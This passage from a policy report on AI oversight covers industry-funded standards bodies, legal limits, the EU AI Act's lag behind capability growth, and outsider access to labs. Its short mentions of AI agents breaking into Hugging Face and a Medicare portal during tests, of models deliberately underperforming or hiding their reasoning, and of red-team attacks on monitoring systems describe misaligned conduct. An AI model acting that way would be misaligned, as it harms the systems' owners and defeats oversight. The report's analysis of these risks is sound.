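In July 2026, soon after Hassabis published his plan, three specialists proposed a way to use industry's money without letting it buy the standards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen used to be chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi used to be chief AI adviser at NIST. Kat Duffy runs an AI programme at the Council. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but only if its founders settle five questions:

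- **Independence.** If companies pay for their own evaluations, the evaluators face the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate. FINRA's public majority may not be enough, because public governors' own conflicts of interest can gradually pull the board away from public priorities.
- **National security.** Some test results will themselves be dangerous secrets, and a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. Too much secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies, while excessive caution could leave dangerous abilities untested.
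- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by industry as a judge of international standards. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent.** Companies currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and employ most of the people who know how to test the models.
- **Measurement.** Benchmarks quickly become too easy, results often come without any estimate of their uncertainty, and a certificate can go out of date when the model changes.

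Their main proposal is to separate three functions that a single standards body might otherwise combine.

| Function | Who would pay | Who might do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: defining "safe" and "tested" | Neutral funders, with no money from AI companies | Not named |
| Infrastructure: shared tools for running tests | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Not spelled out | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights |

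Suppose a model passes a hacking test only when its computing budget is small. Under this design, a developer could pay for the machines and software that run the test, but it couldn't pay the people who decide how large the budget must be. That deals directly with lenient thresholds. Seats for public-interest groups and protected funding for tests of privacy and other rights would make it harder to leave out harms that companies don't fear. Shared tools would also spare smaller developers from having to build their own.

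The separation isn't complete, because tools affect what evaluators can measure. If companies paid for excellent software for hacking tests and nothing comparable for fraud, evaluators would probably learn much more about hacking than about fraud. Neutral money could come from Congress or foundations, but CAISI's troubles show how exposed a publicly funded body can be to politics, and Epoch AI's dependence on a single donor shows the risk of relying on foundations. One of the suggested evaluators, the Center for Democracy & Technology, has also long accepted donations from technology companies.

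Nguyen and colleagues try to limit dependence in another way, by putting money and model access in the same agreement. A company would commit both for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, and couldn't quietly withdraw either. An evaluator would then have less reason to soften a report to get invited back. But a company that disliked the terms could decline to sign. Only a law could make every frontier developer take part, and a voluntary body could still become an excuse to delay legislation.

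It also can't make weak tests reliable. Tabassi, in the discussion that Klonick and colleagues published, compares the planned body with America's drug regulator, which could rely on a largely settled method, the randomised trial. An AI body would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". She adds that regulation can make tests less reliable, because developers start training models to pass any test that controls access to the market. The proposed response is to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single score, and to acknowledge that early results are provisional. This reduces false confidence but doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a developer could follow a good procedure and still produce a dangerous one.

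The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in reducing companies' control over their evaluators. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government set binding standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers itself and accredit private verifiers. Developers would choose some of these verifiers, but in the final phase the government would assign one for each area of risk. Assigned verifiers would have less reason to compete for clients by being lenient. However, the government would need enough expertise to set the standards and recognise a bad audit, which brings back the staffing problem that industry funding was meant to solve.

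### Whether a private AI regulator would be constitutional

If Congress gave an industry body legal powers, developers could challenge those powers in court. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law examines this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He thinks supporters of such a body may underestimate the constitutional barriers and the ways audited self-regulation has failed before. He still takes the argument for private expertise seriously, and notes that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government.

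The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed analysis of the same question in August 2026. The basic rule is that Congress can't give private parties unsupervised power to coerce others. Courts have let private bodies help to regulate when public officials supervise them and keep the final say. A body that publishes voluntary tests raises few difficulties, but one that can fine a developer, demand its internal records or keep its model off the market needs much closer public control.

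Two court cases suggest limits on the power of private regulators. FINRA wanted to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion could put the firm out of business. Congress had also given a private authority power to write safety rules for horse racing. In 2022 another appeals court found this unconstitutional because the supervising agency couldn't properly change the rules. Congress amended the law within weeks to give the agency that power.

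If a private body had to wait for a federal agency's review before blocking an AI release, a dangerous model might stay on sale in the meantime. But a court might strike down the body's decision if it acted before the review. A statute could set short deadlines for the agency and specify in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. The Cato analysis recommends rules of this sort.

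It also argues from FINRA's history that supervision tends to grow. In the 1930s William Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after experience exposed gaps in the exchanges' own policing, Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change their rules. An AI body with a broad remit could grow in the same way, adding the approvals and delays its founders had hoped to avoid.

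So Cato would split the job. One private body might test for hacking skills under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would define which models counted as frontier and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. The private bodies could write and update tests, but a public agency would make or promptly review any decision that forced a company to act.

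This would help prevent lenient thresholds, since CAISI would set the minimum, and the exclusion of rivals, since a developer could appeal to a public body. It suits some dangers better than others. There is an obvious agency to oversee hacking, but a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control doesn't clearly fall under cybersecurity or health. Frontier models are also general-purpose, so one release might need approval from several bodies, and a delay at any of them would hold it up.

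A public supervisor would still be subject to politics. Rozenshtein and Brundage favour building one out of CAISI's testing staff, inside the Commerce Department but separate from NIST. They concede that without truly independent agencies, any supervisor will follow the party in power, wherever in government it is placed. A supervisor would reduce the founders' control over an AI standards body, but it could make the body stricter or laxer after each election.

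### What antitrust law allows

As a purely private body, SAFA would avoid most of these constitutional problems, but it would still be subject to competition law. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally accept common technical standards because they help customers compare products, but are less tolerant when members use a standard to shut out a rival.

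The leading example is a 1980 vote on electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. A fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit, which competed with steel. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the largest producer of steel conduit antitrust immunity, even though local governments routinely turned the association's code into law. The association had followed its own rules, but that didn't excuse members with a financial interest for packing the meeting.

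An open-model developer could bring a similar claim if SAFA's founders set a threshold to keep its products off the market. The developer would have to show that the standard harmed competition, and the founders could defend the standard more easily if they had a plausible safety reason for it. The case would probably take years, and the models in dispute would be obsolete by the time it ended.

SAFA could lower the risk by admitting any developer, publishing its reasons and letting outsiders appeal. An American law of 2004 limits the damages that standards organisations may have to pay if they are open, balance different interests and provide due process, but the limit doesn't cover the companies taking part. A body run by three large developers might also struggle to show that it balances interests.

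A joint slowdown is legally much riskier than a joint test. If three developers agreed to delay their next models, they would be limiting what they sell, and a safety motive may not be an adequate defense. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. A short delay to fix a specific flaw would be easier to defend than an open-ended agreement to build less capable models. Each company remains free to slow down alone, and Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would do so. But a company acting alone may lose customers to its rivals, which is why developers want to coordinate.

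Government supervision would also help with the antitrust problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC authority to oversee those rates. A supervised AI body might gain similar protection, and Congress could write an explicit exemption for safety pauses. SAFA's founders gave up this possible protection, as well as a check on their power, when they dropped federal oversight.

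Antitrust law deals with the exclusion of rivals better than with the other possible failures. It can occasionally help with weak safety standards. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. But antitrust law doesn't address harms that SAFA's tests leave out, and it can't make a body less dependent on its members for information. It may even make developers wary of safety agreements that would benefit the public.

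### AI safety rules for listed companies

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small American exchange, has proposed using stock-market rules instead of a new AI body. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (1 December 2026), the rules would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. American exchanges write their own listing rules but must file changes with the SEC, so the plan starts with an existing public supervisor and doesn't need a new law.

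The exchange has used listing rules in this way before. Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Listing Standards* describes five SEC-approved principles, including that companies should consider a broader group of stakeholders. AI safety would be more technical, and the value of a yearly examination would depend on whether the examiner tested the safeguards or only checked that the company had a policy. If the company chose and paid the examiner, the examiner would again have an incentive to be lenient.

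Public reports could still make outsiders less dependent on what companies choose to reveal. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) studied more than 7,800 filings about AI on the form that American companies use to report major events. They found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. They want the form to include a dedicated place for AI incidents, and they want the SEC to issue guidance on which AI risks are "material", meaning important to investors. Some dangers would still go unreported, because harm to the public may cost the company nothing.

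The bigger weakness is that developers can choose another exchange. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies can list on both exchanges, so Anthropic could add an LTSE listing without leaving Nasdaq. But this also makes removal from LTSE a weak penalty for failing an examination, because investors could keep trading the company's shares on Nasdaq.

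A rule covering every exchange would be harder to avoid. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the SEC to make all exchanges require independent audit committees at listed companies. Congress could do something similar for AI safety, though the rule wouldn't cover private or foreign developers. Without new legislation, the SEC might not have the authority to do this. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC-approved Nasdaq rule on disclosing board diversity because the rule was too remote from the purposes of securities law. The Long-Term Stock Exchange would have a better argument if it tied its rule to risks that could damage a company's finances, but that would limit the rule to harms that investors care about.

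Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argued in October that a company shouldn't warn of a possible catastrophe and then sell shares before a public authority can assess the danger or stop deployment. Anthropic's sale went ahead five weeks later. LTSE's rule would give investors and the public more information about such dangers, but the exchange could only remove a company's shares from its own listings, not take a dangerous model off the market.

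## How far governments lag, and why

On 2 August 2026, more than five years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union gained the power to order companies to withdraw AI models from sale. From that day, the Commission's AI Office could also demand documents, evaluate models itself, ask for access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

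### The AI Act's timetable

The table shows the law's progress alongside some of the leading models of the time. The last column gives each model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, from the estimates METR revised in January 2026.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | A leading model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 (2020) | Not re-estimated |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | GPT-4, November 2023 version | About 4 minutes |
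| August 2024 | Law enters into force | GPT-4o (May 2024) | About 5 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 3.5 hours |
| August 2026 | AI Office can enforce those duties | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No reliable figure above 16 hours |

The EU AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law in force. Lawmakers had also written in a 24-month waiting period after that. During the second year of that period, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the AI Office could not yet enforce.

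The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had no provision for general-purpose models. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) explains that it covered only systems designed for specific purposes and presumed that anything outside its listed categories was low-risk. The draft covered software for screening job applicants, but not a model that could screen applicants, write code and give medical advice. The drafters had some warning, since GPT-3 already existed, but ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the draft and reached 100 million users in two months. Parliament and the member states had to add the missing rules during negotiations, while companies lobbied to keep such models out of the law. The negotiators were still arguing about frontier models in the final weeks.

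The technical standards are even further behind. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that date, and by autumn 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, so companies would have had to follow them before the standards were finished.

The Commission responded in November 2025 with a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The proposal made the postponement depend on whether the standards were ready (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), but the final law set fixed dates. Uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement have until 2 December 2027 (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AI built into products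 that other laws already regulate has until August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

National governments were late as well. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their regulators.

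The postponement didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its new powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How much AI changes while a law is pending

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every d months, and a rule takes L months to go from proposal to taking effect. By then the measure has grown by a factor of

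2^(L/d)

If the measure doubles every 4 months (d = 4), it doubles six times in 24 months (L = 24) and becomes 64 times as large. METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months, based on models released from 2019 to 2025. Its latest estimate is about 3.6 months.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a quarterly update of tests) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
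| 8 months (the Digital Omnibus) | 2.2-fold | 4-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 16 months (the postponement of the first high-risk rules) | 4.9-fold | 16-fold | 22-fold |
| 24 months (a fairly quick law) | 11-fold | 64-fold | 100-fold |

The AI Act's history roughly fits the last column. The time horizon grew about 59-fold in the 21 months between the version of GPT-4 that was current when negotiators agreed on the text and GPT-5, which came out as the duties began. A doubling time of 3.6 months predicts 57-fold growth. METR's trend is partly based on the same models, so this isn't an independent test, but a very large change has already happened once during a single law's phase-in.

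Because the delay is in the exponent, shortening it helps a great deal. With a four-month doubling time, a law that takes one year instead of two faces 8-fold growth instead of 64-fold. Faster AI progress does just as much harm. If the doubling time fell to two months, the two-year law would face 4,096-fold growth, and lawmakers would have to work twice as fast to get back to 64-fold.

AI progress may be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks, so a doubled pace doesn't necessarily halve the doubling time for task length.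 Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

### What the doubling time leaves out

A time horizon 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous or useful, or mean that it can do every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's older set of tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

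The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest. Changing the tasks in that update cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time also depends on the starting date. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, but 89 days for those released since 2024.

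The biggest difficulty may be measuring how AI performs in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the forecast method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

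The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from benchmark scores, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses whether Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two, and whether some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's easily checked ones. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings show clear progress, but nobody can convert them into a doubling time.

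So the right value of d depends on the law's purpose. Lawmakers worried about AI replacing office workers should probably give more weight to the internal data. Benchmarks reflect real hacking more closely than real office work, since a computer can check whether a break-in worked. The AI Security Institute's doubling time of five months for hacking tasks implies 28-fold growth over a two-year law. That is well below 100-fold, but still far too much for a law that assumes AI will stay as it is.

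### Which rules go out of date

This growth makes a law outdated only where its wording depends on what is growing. Laws that name specific tests are probably the worst case. METR released its set of 228 tasks on 29 January 2026, and by 8 May the set could no longer reliably measure the best models. A statute that named that set would have needed amending after 14 weeks.

A fixed computing threshold lasts longer, but cheaper computing eventually pushes unremarkable models over it, and better training methods keep some dangerous ones under it. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission change its threshold through a "delegated act", which avoids the full legislative procedure. Parliament or the member states can block such an act or take the power back, according to Verfassungsblog. But elected politicians have less say in the details, and companies can be less sure what the law will require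 next year.

Duties to report incidents stay useful much longer. California's reporting requirement works the same way for a model with a five-minute horizon and one with a five-day horizon. Liability also lasts, because a court asks who caused the harm and whether they should pay, whatever the technology. The EU kept its 1985 law on defective products for almost forty years before replacing it, partly to make clear that software counts as a product.

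But even a durable duty can rest on an assumption that stops being true. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising a New York Times report). The drafters had assumed that a model could do little harm until customers were using it. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. A duty to report serious incidents during training and testing would have covered the break-in without mentioning any particular capability.

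### Staff, pay and budgets

An agency with good rules still needs people to apply them. In the first half of 2026 the EU's AI Office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models have 71 people and are expected to gain about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of roughly 111. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

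Pay explains some of the shortage, because no government can match what a company like Anthropic offers. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, while Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 before shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since valued it at $1.5 trillion and made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

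Yet people do take these jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office's safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the AI Security Institute. But the unit had no head, and the office had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser, for which applications had closed the previous December. The Commission could fix slow recruitment, unlike the pay gap, without spending much more.

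In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies buying AI had trouble recruiting specialists who could judge contractors' proposals. The agencies also had a limited understanding of some AI costs and lacked a systematic way to share what they learned with each other. *The Cost of Staying Ahead* (City Zero, 2026) argues that agencies may therefore be deploying systems they can't evaluate independently. Officials who can't tell whether a supplier's product works are also poorly placed to write rules for that supplier.

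Budgets are easier to change than pay scales. The AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million in 2025, roughly a thousandth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed. Congress gave CAISI, under its earlier name, up to $10 million in 2024. Britain's government spends more than £1 trillion a year, so it could double the AI Security Institute's budget with little effect on its finances. The institute couldn't spend the money well immediately, because a limited number of people can test frontier models, but it could buy more computing power.

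### Political choice

Some delays happen because politicians want them. California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill introduced in January 2025. The legislature needed less than nine months each time, so the extra year came from the veto rather than the procedure.

In Europe, fears about competitiveness slowed the AI Act's implementation, according to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report. Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible costs if other countries didn't follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. He also thinks its enforcement is too weak and that it has neglected liability.

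The United States has gone further in this direction. Kornbluh, a former American ambassador and critic of the Trump administration, points out that the administration reversed President Biden's executive order on AI and progress on testing. She quotes Trump as saying in China that the US opposes "anything to control" the technology. Her account is partisan, but the record broadly supports it. In the summer of 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's models within weeks when it wanted to, so slow procedure can't explain why it had no settled process.

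Governments sometimes delay AI rules deliberately rather than through negligence, because the first to regulate may lose investment to others or regulate the wrong thing. *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) fairly describes the response so far as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", but some governments waited because they judged that strict rules would do more harm than they prevented. If they were wrong, they shouldn't blame the pace of technology.

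### Fast governments and slow standards bodies

Governments have acted quickly several times, in AI and elsewhere:

- Italy's data-protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data in March 2023, four months after its launch. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls.
- China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had a final version in force by 15 August. The regulator did not need the approval of an elected parliament.
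- The EU passed the Digital Omnibus in about eight months. As well as postponing duties, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.
- Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it in March 2020.

Italy could act so soon because it used the EU's data-protection law, which had applied since 2018 and didn't mention chatbots. That is a good argument for putting broad duties in place before anyone knows what they will be needed for. The coronavirus law shows that a parliament can pass a law in days, though with very little time to find mistakes.

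Private bodies can be as slow as legislatures. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement was one example, and the late European standards are another, since most members of the committee writing them work for companies or consultancies. Companies' own governance has also grown slowly. *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a survey in which the number of AI-specific governance jobs rose by 17% in 2025. The share of businesses without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, which is progress, but businesses that adopt a policy still have to put it into practice.

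How fast a body acts seems to depend more on how many parties have to agree than on whether it is public or private. Italy's authority, the US Commerce Department and a single AI company can each decide alone. The EU needs a majority in Parliament and the support of enough of its 27 member states, and an international standard needs consensus among national bodies that want different things. If this is right, SAFA might be quick with three founders but would slow down as it admitted their competitors, which critics want it to do because a body of three is hard to trust.

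### How much of the lag is a choice

Contested AI laws seem to take at least eight or nine months to pass with proper debate, judging by the Omnibus and SB 53. At METR's latest doubling time, nine months allows almost 6-fold growth. So no legislature can keep up by passing a new law each time the models improve, and that part of the lag is inherent.

Much of the rest of the lag is a choice. Lawmakers chose the AI Act's two-year phase-in, Newsom chose to veto SB 1047, and governments set the budgets of the institutes that test models. Some of these choices had good reasons. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within nine months, the law would have had no rules for ChatGPT, and lawmakers would have had to start amending it a year later. The slow negotiation gave them time to learn that general-purpose models mattered. It is harder to see what they learned between December 2023, when they agreed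 on the text, and August 2026, when the AI Office could enforce it, and that wait mostly gave companies time to prepare.

Another part of the lag affects everyone, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. According to Zweifel-Keegan, former NIST adviser Elham Tabassi worries about chains of AI agents in which each works from another's output, because errors build up and the chain is only as safe as its weakest agent. An industry body would face the same gaps in the science as a public one, even if it could pay its researchers more.

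A government can prevent most of the avoidable lag by putting slow-changing duties in the statute and letting an agency change the tests. If the agency updated the tests every quarter, models' time horizons would grow about 1.8-fold between updates, the same as under the industry-funded body that Hassabis proposes. This would require a small group with the authority and skills to revise the tests without amending the law, but the group wouldn't have to be part of the industry.

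## Who gets to see inside the AI companies

An agency can revise its tests every quarter only if it can see what the newest models do, and the developers control most of that information. Outsiders might be able to interpret it as well as the companies can if the companies let them in, although some supporters of industry monitoring conclude that only the companies know enough to do it. The best evidence on this question comes from autumn 2026, when Anthropic let a team from the nonprofit METR study how fast its research was moving.

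### What each kind of access reveals

An outsider might ask a developer for six things.

| Access to | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | What customers and criminals can do with it today | Abilities that safeguards block, and anything about unreleased models |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if someone stole it or got round the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
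| Reasoning records | Whether the model recognised a test or looked for a way to cheat | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Training details | Whether the test questions were in the training data, and how fast later models may improve | How people use the finished model |
| Records of internal use | What the company's own AI agents do, including accidents before release | Why managers accepted a risk |
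| Staff interviews | Disagreements, and evidence that outsiders didn't know to ask for | Whatever staff forget or keep quiet about |

Public models can give a misleading picture of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models rule out that conclusion, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

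Reasoning records are the text a model produces while working through a problem. They help testers tell whether a model that did badly on a dangerous task lacked the skill or held back. But a developer could have trained the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, and testers couldn't rule that out by reading the records alone. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, but it had to trust that OpenAI had answered truthfully (METR, 2025).

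Testing a finished model also reveals nothing about incidents such as the OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian Medicare portal. To learn about those, outsiders need to see how a company runs and monitors its agents. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. The first was at Anthropic, and the second, with a Redwood Research employee, was at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

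Raw internal data matters because a company can summarise it badly. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, which METR lists as internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In May METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

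### The terms of access

All the main British and American arrangements depend on the developer's consent.

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | When outsiders get access | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Before release, if the developer agrees | Detailed results for some models, such as Mythos |
| CAISI | Yes | Before release, under agreements with developers | Little recently; it had stopped publishing research by November 2026 |
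| METR's pilot with four developers | Yes, and it could withdraw without the public knowing | During one month in early 2026, regardless of releases | METR's own conclusions, without details that companies removed |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Yes | Continuing, regardless of releases | METR's own conclusions, with redactions |

The EU is the main exception, because its AI Office gained legal powers over access in August 2026. The House of Commons business committee wants similar powers for Britain.

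The United States chose a voluntary system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and the law firm summary Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes roughly this procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
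3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST were to build the benchmark, and an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware. Like Hassabis's held-out tests, a secret benchmark is hard to train on, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon might never meet the threshold. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the order's terms.

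The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing, but lawyers doubt that developers can freely refuse the review. National-security scrutiny and reputational damage could make it close to compulsory in practice, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also asks whether officials might use early access to impose informal requirements. That concern looks reasonable, since the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in the same month. Businesses that use the models could also wait longer for new ones because of the review, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

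The framework was still unfinished in July. By September, American agencies were reviewing new models, and the developers apparently felt unable to refuse when the White House asked them to make AISI wait. The voluntary White House accord has since added a promise of outside auditors, but no statute yet requires a developer to submit a model for federal review.

METR has gradually won better terms. OpenAI reviewed METR's published evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions as details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. METR had sent OpenAI that report on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. Sato wrote that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions.

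In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could remove their own confidential information or quietly withdraw. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, to keep good relations with them, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment. These admissions are better evidence of the pressure on evaluators than critics' suspicions are.

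In October Anthropic gave a six-person METR team company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company wants evaluators to examine it and publish reasoned conclusions.

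### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already begun its most ambitious study, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

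METR's headline result was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace. The published part of the case relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores. METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025:

- Its main estimate was that growth had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
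- Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4 times.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Someone relying only on the published numbers could fairly say that AI progress had sped up, but could not be confident that it had doubled.

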